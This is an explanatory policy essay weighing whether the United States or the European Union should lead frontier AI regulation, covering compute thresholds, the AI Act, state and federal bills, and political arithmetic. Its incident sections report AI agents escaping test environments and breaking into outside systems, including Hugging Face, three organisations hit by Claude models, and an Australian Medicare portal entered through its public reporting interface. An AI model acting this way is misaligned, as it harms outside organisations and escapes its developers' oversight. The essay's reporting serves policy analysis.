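# Should the United States or the European Union Lead in Regulating Frontier AI?

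## What is being regulated, and what it means to lead

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each of these models can write, program, translate, analyse images and do many other tasks. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, counts only a handful of firms with the computing resources, expertise and funding to keep up. Most of them are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, Meta and xAI. The most comprehensive binding law on their models is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The United States, as of early December 2026, has no federal statute written for frontier AI. The question of which of the two should lead arises because most of the firms are in one and the most comprehensive law is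 in the other.

### Why laws count arithmetic

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but most of them define the models they regulate by the amount of computation used in training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, through an immense number of elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Several American texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

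Both numbers measure the total operations used in training, not operations per second, though people often confuse the two. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which GovInfo publishes, used both measures. It told the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the European training threshold in a little over a day and the American one in about twelve days.

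The AI Act's recitals give two reasons for counting the operations used to train a model. The first is that computation roughly tracks capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it one of the "relevant approximations", adds that the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, and expects the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The second is that a company knows the figure early. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that developers plan training far ahead and allocate the computation up front. They can therefore notify the regulator before the model exists, earlier than any test of capability would allow, and must do so within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold.

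President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal database CounselStack, but its computing threshold is still in use. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CounselStack's text of the law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not enacted, has nearly the same definition. Both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages.

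The tenfold difference between the thresholds affects how many models each rule covers. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counted three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the European rule covers about eighteen models and an American one covers three, none of them from Anthropic or Google. Three is probably too low, because most developers don't disclose their training figures and the newest models are hard for outsiders to estimate. Even so, the European rule clearly covers more models.

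Counting operations can miss small models that are dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter state bill, in September 2024. He argued that by looking only at the largest models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said had cost only about $6 million to train, although CSIS notes that the full cost of developing it seems to have been much higher.

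The AI Act has some protection against this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below the threshold to the category if its capabilities or impact match those of the top models, and it must revise the threshold when the state of the art requires. A developer can also argue that its model does not belong in the category despite being above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would be more rigid, since the responsible official could only raise the thresholds. It would classify companies by their finances as well as by computing operations, keeping its heaviest duties for "very large" developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

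The White House has tried another approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. These tests measure what lawmakers care about, but outsiders cannot check the standard, and a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be covered.

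### The break-ins of summer 2026

Officials on both sides of the Atlantic now argue from a series of incidents that came to light from 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible and had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised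 access to an outside organisation's real systems. OpenAI's later technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what has changed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also cites the Hugging Face hack when she calls for international rules, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats preparing to take over Congress have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda.

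All of this happened during testing, not in a product that a customer had bought. This affects which law can apply to such events and what it would mean for a government to lead.

### Four things "lead" can mean

The plainest meaning of leading is legislating first, and by that measure Europe is ahead. The EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Biden's executive order came earlier, but it relied on a wartime production law and was revoked after the presidency changed. California's SB 53 was the first American state law of this kind to take effect. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The White House Accord hardly counts, because companies signed it voluntarily (Associated Press,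 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The EU was first to pass a law, but the US was first to issue an order that a company had to obey. On 12 June 2026, as CSIS recounts, the US government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It did this without an AI statute. The Commission gained its powers to demand documents, run evaluations and fine developers on 2 August 2026, with a unit of 36 people to use them, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Four months later, it had sent questions to companies but had taken no decision against a frontier developer.

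A government can also lead by writing rules that others copy, even if those rules bind nobody. Biden's order is the best example. It is no longer in force, but its threshold is still the reference point for most American state bills. According to CSIS, the order was also a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were working on their own chapter on frontier models at about the same time. CSIS concludes that the two sides' rules evolved together and doubts that Europe simply exported its model. Some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties.

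The last meaning of leading is binding the companies that matter, which is usually what people who fear a catastrophe have in mind. The two jurisdictions' rules would begin to cover companies at different points. A foreign developer comes under the AI Act by placing a model on the market, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as first making it available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or a programming interface. The FRONTIER Act would define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. An American law with that definition would bind a company from the first day of a training run, even if it never sold the model, whereas the AI Act's reach over foreign developers depends, at least in part, on their wanting European customers.

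### Two things "should" can mean

People who agree on every fact above can still disagree about who should lead, because they are answering different questions. One is which jurisdiction would do the most good if it acted. Answering it means setting politics aside and comparing the effects of a competent US law with those of a competent, well-enforced EU law. The other is which jurisdiction people should press to act, given today's politics.

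The answers can differ. Someone may believe that an American statute would be worth twice a European one and still spend the coming year working in Brussels, because the European law already exists and only its enforcement is in doubt. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed these calculations but did not settle them. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. But President Trump, whose administration has consistently favoured deregulation, is still in office.

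The second question also depends on who is asking. An Ohio voter is represented in Congress but not in the European Parliament, while a foundation that funds advocacy on both continents can choose which side to back. Much of the writing on who should lead seems to be addressed to readers in the foundation's position.

### Comparing two governments' influence

Four factors are enough to compare how much influence each government would have over frontier AI.

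Reach is the share of the world's frontier development that a law would bind. Strictness is how much the law would require of companies. CSIS considers EU rules stricter than any American state's because they apply to more models and also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, while the state laws cover only mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The third factor is the chance that the law is adopted and enforced. Most of the doubt is about adoption in the United States and enforcement in Europe. Durability is how long the rules last. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. A European regulation is harder to undo, although EU legislators amended parts of the AI Act within two years of passing it.

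It makes sense to multiply the factors, because if any of them is zero, the product is zero. Even a perfect law has no influence if it never passes or nobody enforces it.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an American law and a European law are equally strict and durable, so those factors cancel out. If the American law would reach 0.9 of frontier development and has a 0.25 chance of adoption, its score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the European law reaches 0.5 and has a 0.6 chance of enforcement, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so Europe scores higher.

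Europe's lead in this example is fragile. The United States moves ahead if its chance of adopting the law exceeds one third (0.30 ÷ 0.9 = 0.333), if the European chance drops below 0.45, or if the American law is more than a third stricter than the European one. But the example favors the United States in one respect, because it assumes that a law passed by Congress would certainly be enforced. If the chance of enforcement were 0.8, the American score would fall to 0.18, and the chance of adoption would have to exceed about 0.42 for the United States to move ahead.

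The two questions about "should" have different answers under the same numbers. If both chances are set to 1, which removes politics, the United States scores 0.9 and Europe 0.5. With politics included, Europe scores higher. Even so, Europe may not be the better place for advocates to focus, because they need to consider how far their effort moves the odds. Raising the American chance by 0.1 adds 0.09 to its score, while raising the European chance by 0.1 adds only 0.05. If effort moved both chances equally, it would do more good in Washington, but nobody has good evidence on whether it does move them equally.

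The arithmetic has two important faults. It treats the factors as independent, but stricter rules are less likely to be adopted. In CSIS's survey of American state bills, the strictest proposals failed and the modest ones became law. More seriously, the arithmetic leaves out how one law changes the odds of the other. If a European fine on an American company persuaded Congress to write its own rules, and the chance of American adoption rose from 0.25 to 0.35, the American score would rise from 0.225 to 0.315 because of the EU. If the fine provoked a backlash and the chance fell to 0.15, the score would fall to 0.135. Either effect is large enough to decide the comparison, and it is disputed whether European law makes American rules more or less likely.

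A high score also indicates only influence, so a reader who expects frontier regulation to do harm can accept the arithmetic and still prefer the lowest score.

### Dates, 2024 to December 2026

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) dates the federal bill's introduction to 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and ten days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began.

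| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 order on AI | CounselStack |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government bars non-US citizens from two Anthropic models | CSIS |
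| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in that OpenAI later attributes to its own models | The Record |
| 23 July 2026 | House members of both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act | Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | European Commission |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord | Associated Press |
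| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| By 24 November 2026 | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents | Uuk |
| By 1 December 2026 | Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, still not enacted | Lau and colleagues |

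## The argument that the United States should act first

The argument that the United States should act first begins with where the frontier AI companies are based. No prominent text appears to make the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it, in four premises, from pieces that researchers, company staff and the companies themselves have published.

1. The leading frontier developers are American, and so are the companies that own most of the world's AI computing power and design most of its AI chips.
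2. Some of the gravest risks arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally, before it sells anything.
3. A company's home government can reach those stages more directly than a foreign government can.
4. Other states, China included, are unlikely to accept limits on frontier AI that Washington does not place on its own companies.

Some people conclude from these premises that American action matters as much as European law, because even a well-enforced AI Act would leave a serious gap if the United States did nothing. Others draw the stronger conclusion that American action matters more, so a competent American law would be better than a competent European one if only one were possible.

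The weak conclusion is fairly easy to support. The first three premises concern how far a law would reach, and they don't settle how strict it would be, how likely it is to pass or how long it would last. The strong conclusion also requires that European law do little to influence training outside Europe, and that an American law not be much weaker than the European one. CSIS found that the EU's rules are stricter than any American state's, which already puts the second requirement in doubt.

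### Who holds the pieces

The best-known piece of this argument is *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that employees of frontier AI developers published on 28 July 2026. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

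A launch-day copy of the list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. Mowshowitz relays a rough tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the launch, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Hardly anyone from xAI appears to have signed.

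The letter does not mention the European Union and contains no request for a law from Congress. Two OpenAI employees who signed it went further in comments that Mowshowitz collected. Jason Wolfe wanted to start with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, thought a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with and would sway other countries.

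OpenAI made the most direct call for American law. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to ask Congress to pass, before adjourning, mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He argued that the United States has to establish credible standards at home if it is to lead abroad. Another of his posts, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described the state laws and a coming national standard as the groundwork for a US-led global framework. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a federal framework modelled on the state laws and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models.

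OpenAI has an interest in the rules it proposes. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the company made its September call after its own agents had gone rogue. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and does not want them to become a policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on his list. When OpenAI asked California in August to toughen SB 53, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned its motives, since strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. An earlier letter from OpenAI to Governor Newsom instead warned against state-by-state rules and asked California to align with national standards.

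Anthropic endorsed the July letter, and its staff supplied a little under half of the early signatures. According to Willison, the company has separately called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's lead, though the company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, a week after it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

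These interests are a reason to distrust the companies' advice on what a law should contain, but they are much less of a reason to doubt the premises, which outsiders can check.

Some people without a stake in the companies accept parts of the argument. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that computer chips are a key place to intervene, because the race would have to slow down if nobody could get giant stocks of them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But Krueger was arguing for a worldwide limit and did not conclude that the United States should act first.

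### Where the developers, computing power and chips are

The first premise is the easiest to test. The figures below come from the United Nations University (UNU) summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and the data pages and *Geopolitics of AI* from Epoch AI, the research group whose estimates CSIS also used. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a common unit of computing power.

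| What the figure measures | Figure | Date | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models by country | US 50, China 30 | 2025 | Count of high-impact models | UNU |
| Performance of AI computing clusters | US about 75%, China 15% | May 2025 | Database of individual clusters, by location | Epoch AI |
| AI chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own | 71% of world computing power | End of 2025 | Chip acquisitions in H100 equivalents, by owner | Epoch AI |
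| China's share of AI computing capacity | About 11% | 2026 | Chip-ownership data, in gigawatts | Europe 2031 |
| Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity | Over 60% | 2026 report | World total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents | UNU |
| Huawei's output of AI computing power | Under 4% of Nvidia's | 2026 | Forecast | Epoch AI |

The model counts vary between accounts of the same report. Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models on one page, perhaps because its database had changed. The ratio of American to Chinese models is about 1.7 to one either way. For the rest of the world there is only a weak secondhand summary, Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, which lists five models from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. On those counts the American share is about 56%. The same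 summary credits OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Anthropic with seven, which together would be roughly three-quarters of the American total.

The United States accounts for a larger share of frontier models than of "notable" models, which are a broader category. All three models that CSIS placed above 10^26 operations came from OpenAI or xAI. Dror Poleg added up estimated training computation by country from Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China together account for nearly all of it.

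Computing capacity is a poor stand-in for frontier development because, as Epoch AI points out, most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other companies' products and research rather than to the frontier laboratories. The 71% figure also counts chips by owner, so it includes those that American companies keep in foreign data centres, and Epoch AI cautions that it does not capture every owner. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives the United States about 75% and the EU less than 5%, but it is not an independent check because the bank cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

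The figures leave out the American industry's dependence on foreign suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Taiwan or the Netherlands could therefore severely restrict the supply of chips. But neither could use that power to inspect how OpenAI tests a model, so this dependence weakens the claim about chips more than the claim about developers.

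Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is based in London, so many of its researchers work under British law, outside both the United States and the EU. An American statute would not bind a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek when it trains in China, and Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 (Stanford HAI, 2026).

The comparison with Europe depends on which measure of the American share is used. In the earlier invented example, an American law that reached 0.9 of frontier development put the United States ahead once its chance of adoption passed about 0.33. If the law reaches only 0.56, the American share of notable models, the chance has to pass about 0.54, and at 0.75, the share of computing clusters, it has to pass 0.40. If the only models that matter are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, all of which are American by CSIS's count,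 the threshold falls to 0.30. The argument for the United States acting first is therefore strongest for people who worry about the largest training runs.

### Risks before release, and the Australian portal

An AI company can run a model internally for long periods, with access to powerful tools and fewer safeguards than the public version has. In July 2026 OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model that it had paused over safety failures (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). The company had used the model on long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical research. Monitored internal use revealed behaviour that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI thought the persistence that made the model useful also gave it more chances to take unauthorised actions.

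The second reason to examine AI systems before release, which also motivated the July letter, is that they may speed up the research that produces their successors. That acceleration would happen inside the laboratory, so a rule that takes effect when a system is sold may come too late.

Events in Australia show how harm can reach another country at this stage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to make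 the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The damage seems to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The delay in reporting the breach alarmed the government more. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It sent that notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the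 breach nine days later.

OpenAI was still evaluating the model and had not released it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). No foreign regulator had cleared or blocked it, because there was no product to assess. A rule about which models may enter the Australian market would not have applied to it.

Foreign governments still had some legal options. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws that criminalise unauthorised intrusion into computers. Australia is considering whether the breach broke its laws, and OpenAI's other products give European officials a reason to question the company. Governments can use these powers only after a breach, and only if somebody discovers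 it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

An American regulator would have faced the same difficulty. OpenAI found the breach in its own logs, nearly two months late, and an official with no right to see those logs gains nothing from being in the same country. A duty to monitor internal agents and report what they do might have helped. Lehane proposes something close to this. Companies would have to give prompt written notice when a model in development gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially" accesses its protected systems or confidential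 information. It is unclear whether a few program files and some unpublished statistics would count as material, or how quickly companies would have to act for notice to be "prompt". OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach because, according to Kwon, it wanted more of the facts first.

### What a home government can reach

The Australian hearing on 6 October also illustrates the third premise. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who apologised. An Australian committee has little power to compel an American executive who stays in the United States, whereas a committee of Congress can subpoena one. American courts can also order a company with offices, staff and records in the United States to hand over documents, and they don't need another country's agreement.

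The US government already has some access to frontier models through CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to CSIS. The government has also held models back. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit what different groups of users could access after officials judged that it had much the same abilities as the Anthropic models under export controls.

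A developer might try to avoid an American law by moving its training runs to a data centre abroad. A statute that applied to the company wherever it trained would mostly prevent this, and few places abroad could host training runs on the same scale. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2031, China 15% and other countries outside the United States about 11%, which leaves the United States with roughly 69%. Work in London would be harder to regulate, since an American order to Google about it could conflict with British law.

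This premise seems sound for inspection, subpoenas and orders during training. Foreign governments may still have influence at that stage, because a company that wants to keep European customers may change how it trains. But the premise is only that Washington's influence is more direct.

### Whether other states would follow

The fourth premise, a prediction about other governments, has the least evidence. Taken literally, it is false, since the EU passed the AI Act without waiting for Washington. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes China as having strong state control, with AI companies effectively subordinate to the state's objectives.

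The premise needs only the narrower, more plausible claim that a government with leading developers will not hold them back at the frontier while American developers carry on. European rules are consistent with this claim because they mostly bind other countries' companies, as Europe has few frontier developers of its own. Chinese control is also consistent with it because that control serves Chinese aims, which include catching up with the United States. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, said that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so survival depends on coordination.

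If no country will slow down alone, the United States won't either, and the race with China is a reason for it not to go first. The signatories seem to have recognized this, since they asked Washington to support an international effort, not to slow American companies on its own. So if the premise is right, any worldwide limit needs American participation, but American participation is not enough.

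Rules that do little to slow developers, such as requirements to report incidents or admit outside testers, are easier for one country to adopt alone. There is some precedent for other governments learning from such rules, since EU negotiators used Biden's order as a benchmark. But the negotiators were already writing their own law, and there is no comparable evidence that Beijing would follow an American example.

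### Able but not willing

A critic can accept all four premises and still object that being best placed to act does not make a state willing to act. CERRE defines state control as requiring both the ability to control AI and the will to do so. If a state could exert full control but has credibly committed not to, companies are as free as they would be under a state with no power over them.

The Trump administration fits part of that description. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by calling for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House considered government review of the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic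 adviser, spoke of models going through a process until they were proved safe. But the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a government's willingness to regulate can change faster than the location of the industry, and that American companies, chips and data centres will still be in the United States after the next election. The administration wanted less regulation, yet it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models within two months of considering review. CSIS concludes that the administration's deregulatory stance gives way when a model crosses a capability threshold that voluntary frameworks did not anticipate. Persuasion may also be most valuable when a government is able to regulate but unwilling.

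The reply works for someone asking which government would do the most good if it acted, but less well for someone deciding where to spend next year's effort. That person needs a reason to think persuasion would succeed, and the four premises do not provide one. So the weak conclusion still holds despite the objection, but the strong one depends on American politics.

### Dependence on the companies

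The other objection is that a government may be too close to its own companies to regulate them well. CERRE lists Amazon and Microsoft among the members that gave its report support or input. According to the report, when a few companies hold most of the power, their small number makes them easier for the state to monitor. But they also deal with the state on more equal terms, which leaves it vulnerable to capture, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

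The American economy depends heavily on these companies. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's figure, and California alone accounted for $218 billion of it, according to The Next Web (2026). A governor or president who slows the industry risks hurting growth, tax revenue and the stock market. The European Union risks less at home by imposing a strict rule on an American developer.

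State lawmaking offers some evidence of industry influence. New York's legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation of models from the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 and then removed it. But Illinois's legislators kept a firm requirement in SB 315, a bill OpenAI says it supported. Modest laws are also not necessarily a sign of capture, since legislators may have found the stricter proposals unworkable.

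A defender of American leadership can point out that Washington has acted against these companies when national security was at stake. The June directive led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models for several weeks, a burden that a government controlled by the industry would be unlikely to impose. The companies also have different interests, so one developer's lobbying can expose another's. And every regulator faces pressure. A European official who fines an American company, for example, has to consider trade with the United States.

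Still, the June directive concerned which foreigners could use a model, and national security officials may care far more about that than about how a company supervises its own agents. New York and California fit this pattern, since both dropped the requirement that would have let outsiders check the companies' work. If Congress does the same, a federal law will probably require companies to publish safety plans they already write, and leave training and internal use largely to their judgment.

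## The argument that the European Union should act first

The argument for the European Union starts from the fact that it already has a law, the AI Act, and a market that American developers want to sell in. Because the Act is in force, acting first now means enforcing it, whether or not the United States ever passes an equivalent. The full argument has five premises, though supporters tend to present only one or two at a time.

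1. The EU already has a binding law on frontier AI and a supervisor, the AI Office, with the power to enforce it.
2. The European market is too large for most frontier developers to give up.
3. Europe has few frontier developers of its own, so its officials are less exposed to their lobbying.
4. A working law gives other governments a tested text to copy.
5. Waiting for Washington may mean having no binding rules during the years that matter.

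The modest version of this argument is that Europe should enforce its law now and not wait for Congress. The stronger version is that anyone who wants frontier AI regulated should work on EU policy before US policy. The stronger version also depends on European rules changing how companies in California build their models, which is much harder to show.

### What supporters say

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the most prominent European statement on frontier AI in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she told the European Parliament that models in development would allow hacking on a level nobody had thought possible, and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about models that can help build more capable versions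 of themselves. She said that the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow down, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

Von der Leyen's phrase for slowing down, "pace the frontier", came from the industry. Employees had used it in the July letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used it the week before. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale.

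The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official list of the president's pledges, has two on frontier AI, neither of which is a new rule. The Commission will bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts, and it will keep working with partner countries on evaluating models. These pledges fall well short of the pause that Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) said her speech supported. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

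Von der Leyen bases her case for European leadership mostly on the EU's standing. She said the AI Act puts the EU "in a position to help shape global efforts", according to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026).

At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in September 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the EU and the United States often end up addressing very similar concerns, and that American safeguards often come through court cases. The headline of Axios' *EU tech chief* has her calling American guardrails inevitable, but that word is not in her quoted remarks. She was replying to a campaign against the European approach. At the same event, Elon Musk said that new things are generally "default illegal" in the EU. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by early October she was arguing that the right kind of regulation builds the trust innovation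 depends on, and that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

An open letter from November 2026 comes closest to making the full argument for enforcement. Three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed it to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow up its questions to companies with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

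Much of this argument draws on the "Brussels Effect", a term coined by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. She argues that this spread requires a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and products that companies would rather not make in separate versions. The theory describes how the EU could have power over companies based elsewhere, but it does not address whether the EU should use that power on frontier AI.

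### A law, a market and few companies to protect

European officials feel vindicated. After a former Anthropic researcher warned in September that AI could kill everyone, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian account of a Politico article.

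National governments have been less diligent. The Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Ευρώπη* (2026) that, by November 2026, sixteen of the 27 member states had missed an August 2025 deadline to name a national authority for the AI Act. Six had named nobody, and ten had made only provisional choices. These delays do little direct harm to the supervision of frontier developers, because the AI Office in Brussels handles general-purpose models. But they suggest that some governments care less about the law than their leaders imply in speeches.

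The size of the European market matters because a developer that sells there comes under the AI Act. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) called the market "huge", and few companies would want to leave it. But a company can also stay in Europe and hold back a single model, which costs far less. Supporters of the EU acting first worry most about the newest and most capable models, and a developer can hold one of those back while using it internally. The argument from market size is therefore more convincing when applied to a company's whole business than to its most dangerous model.

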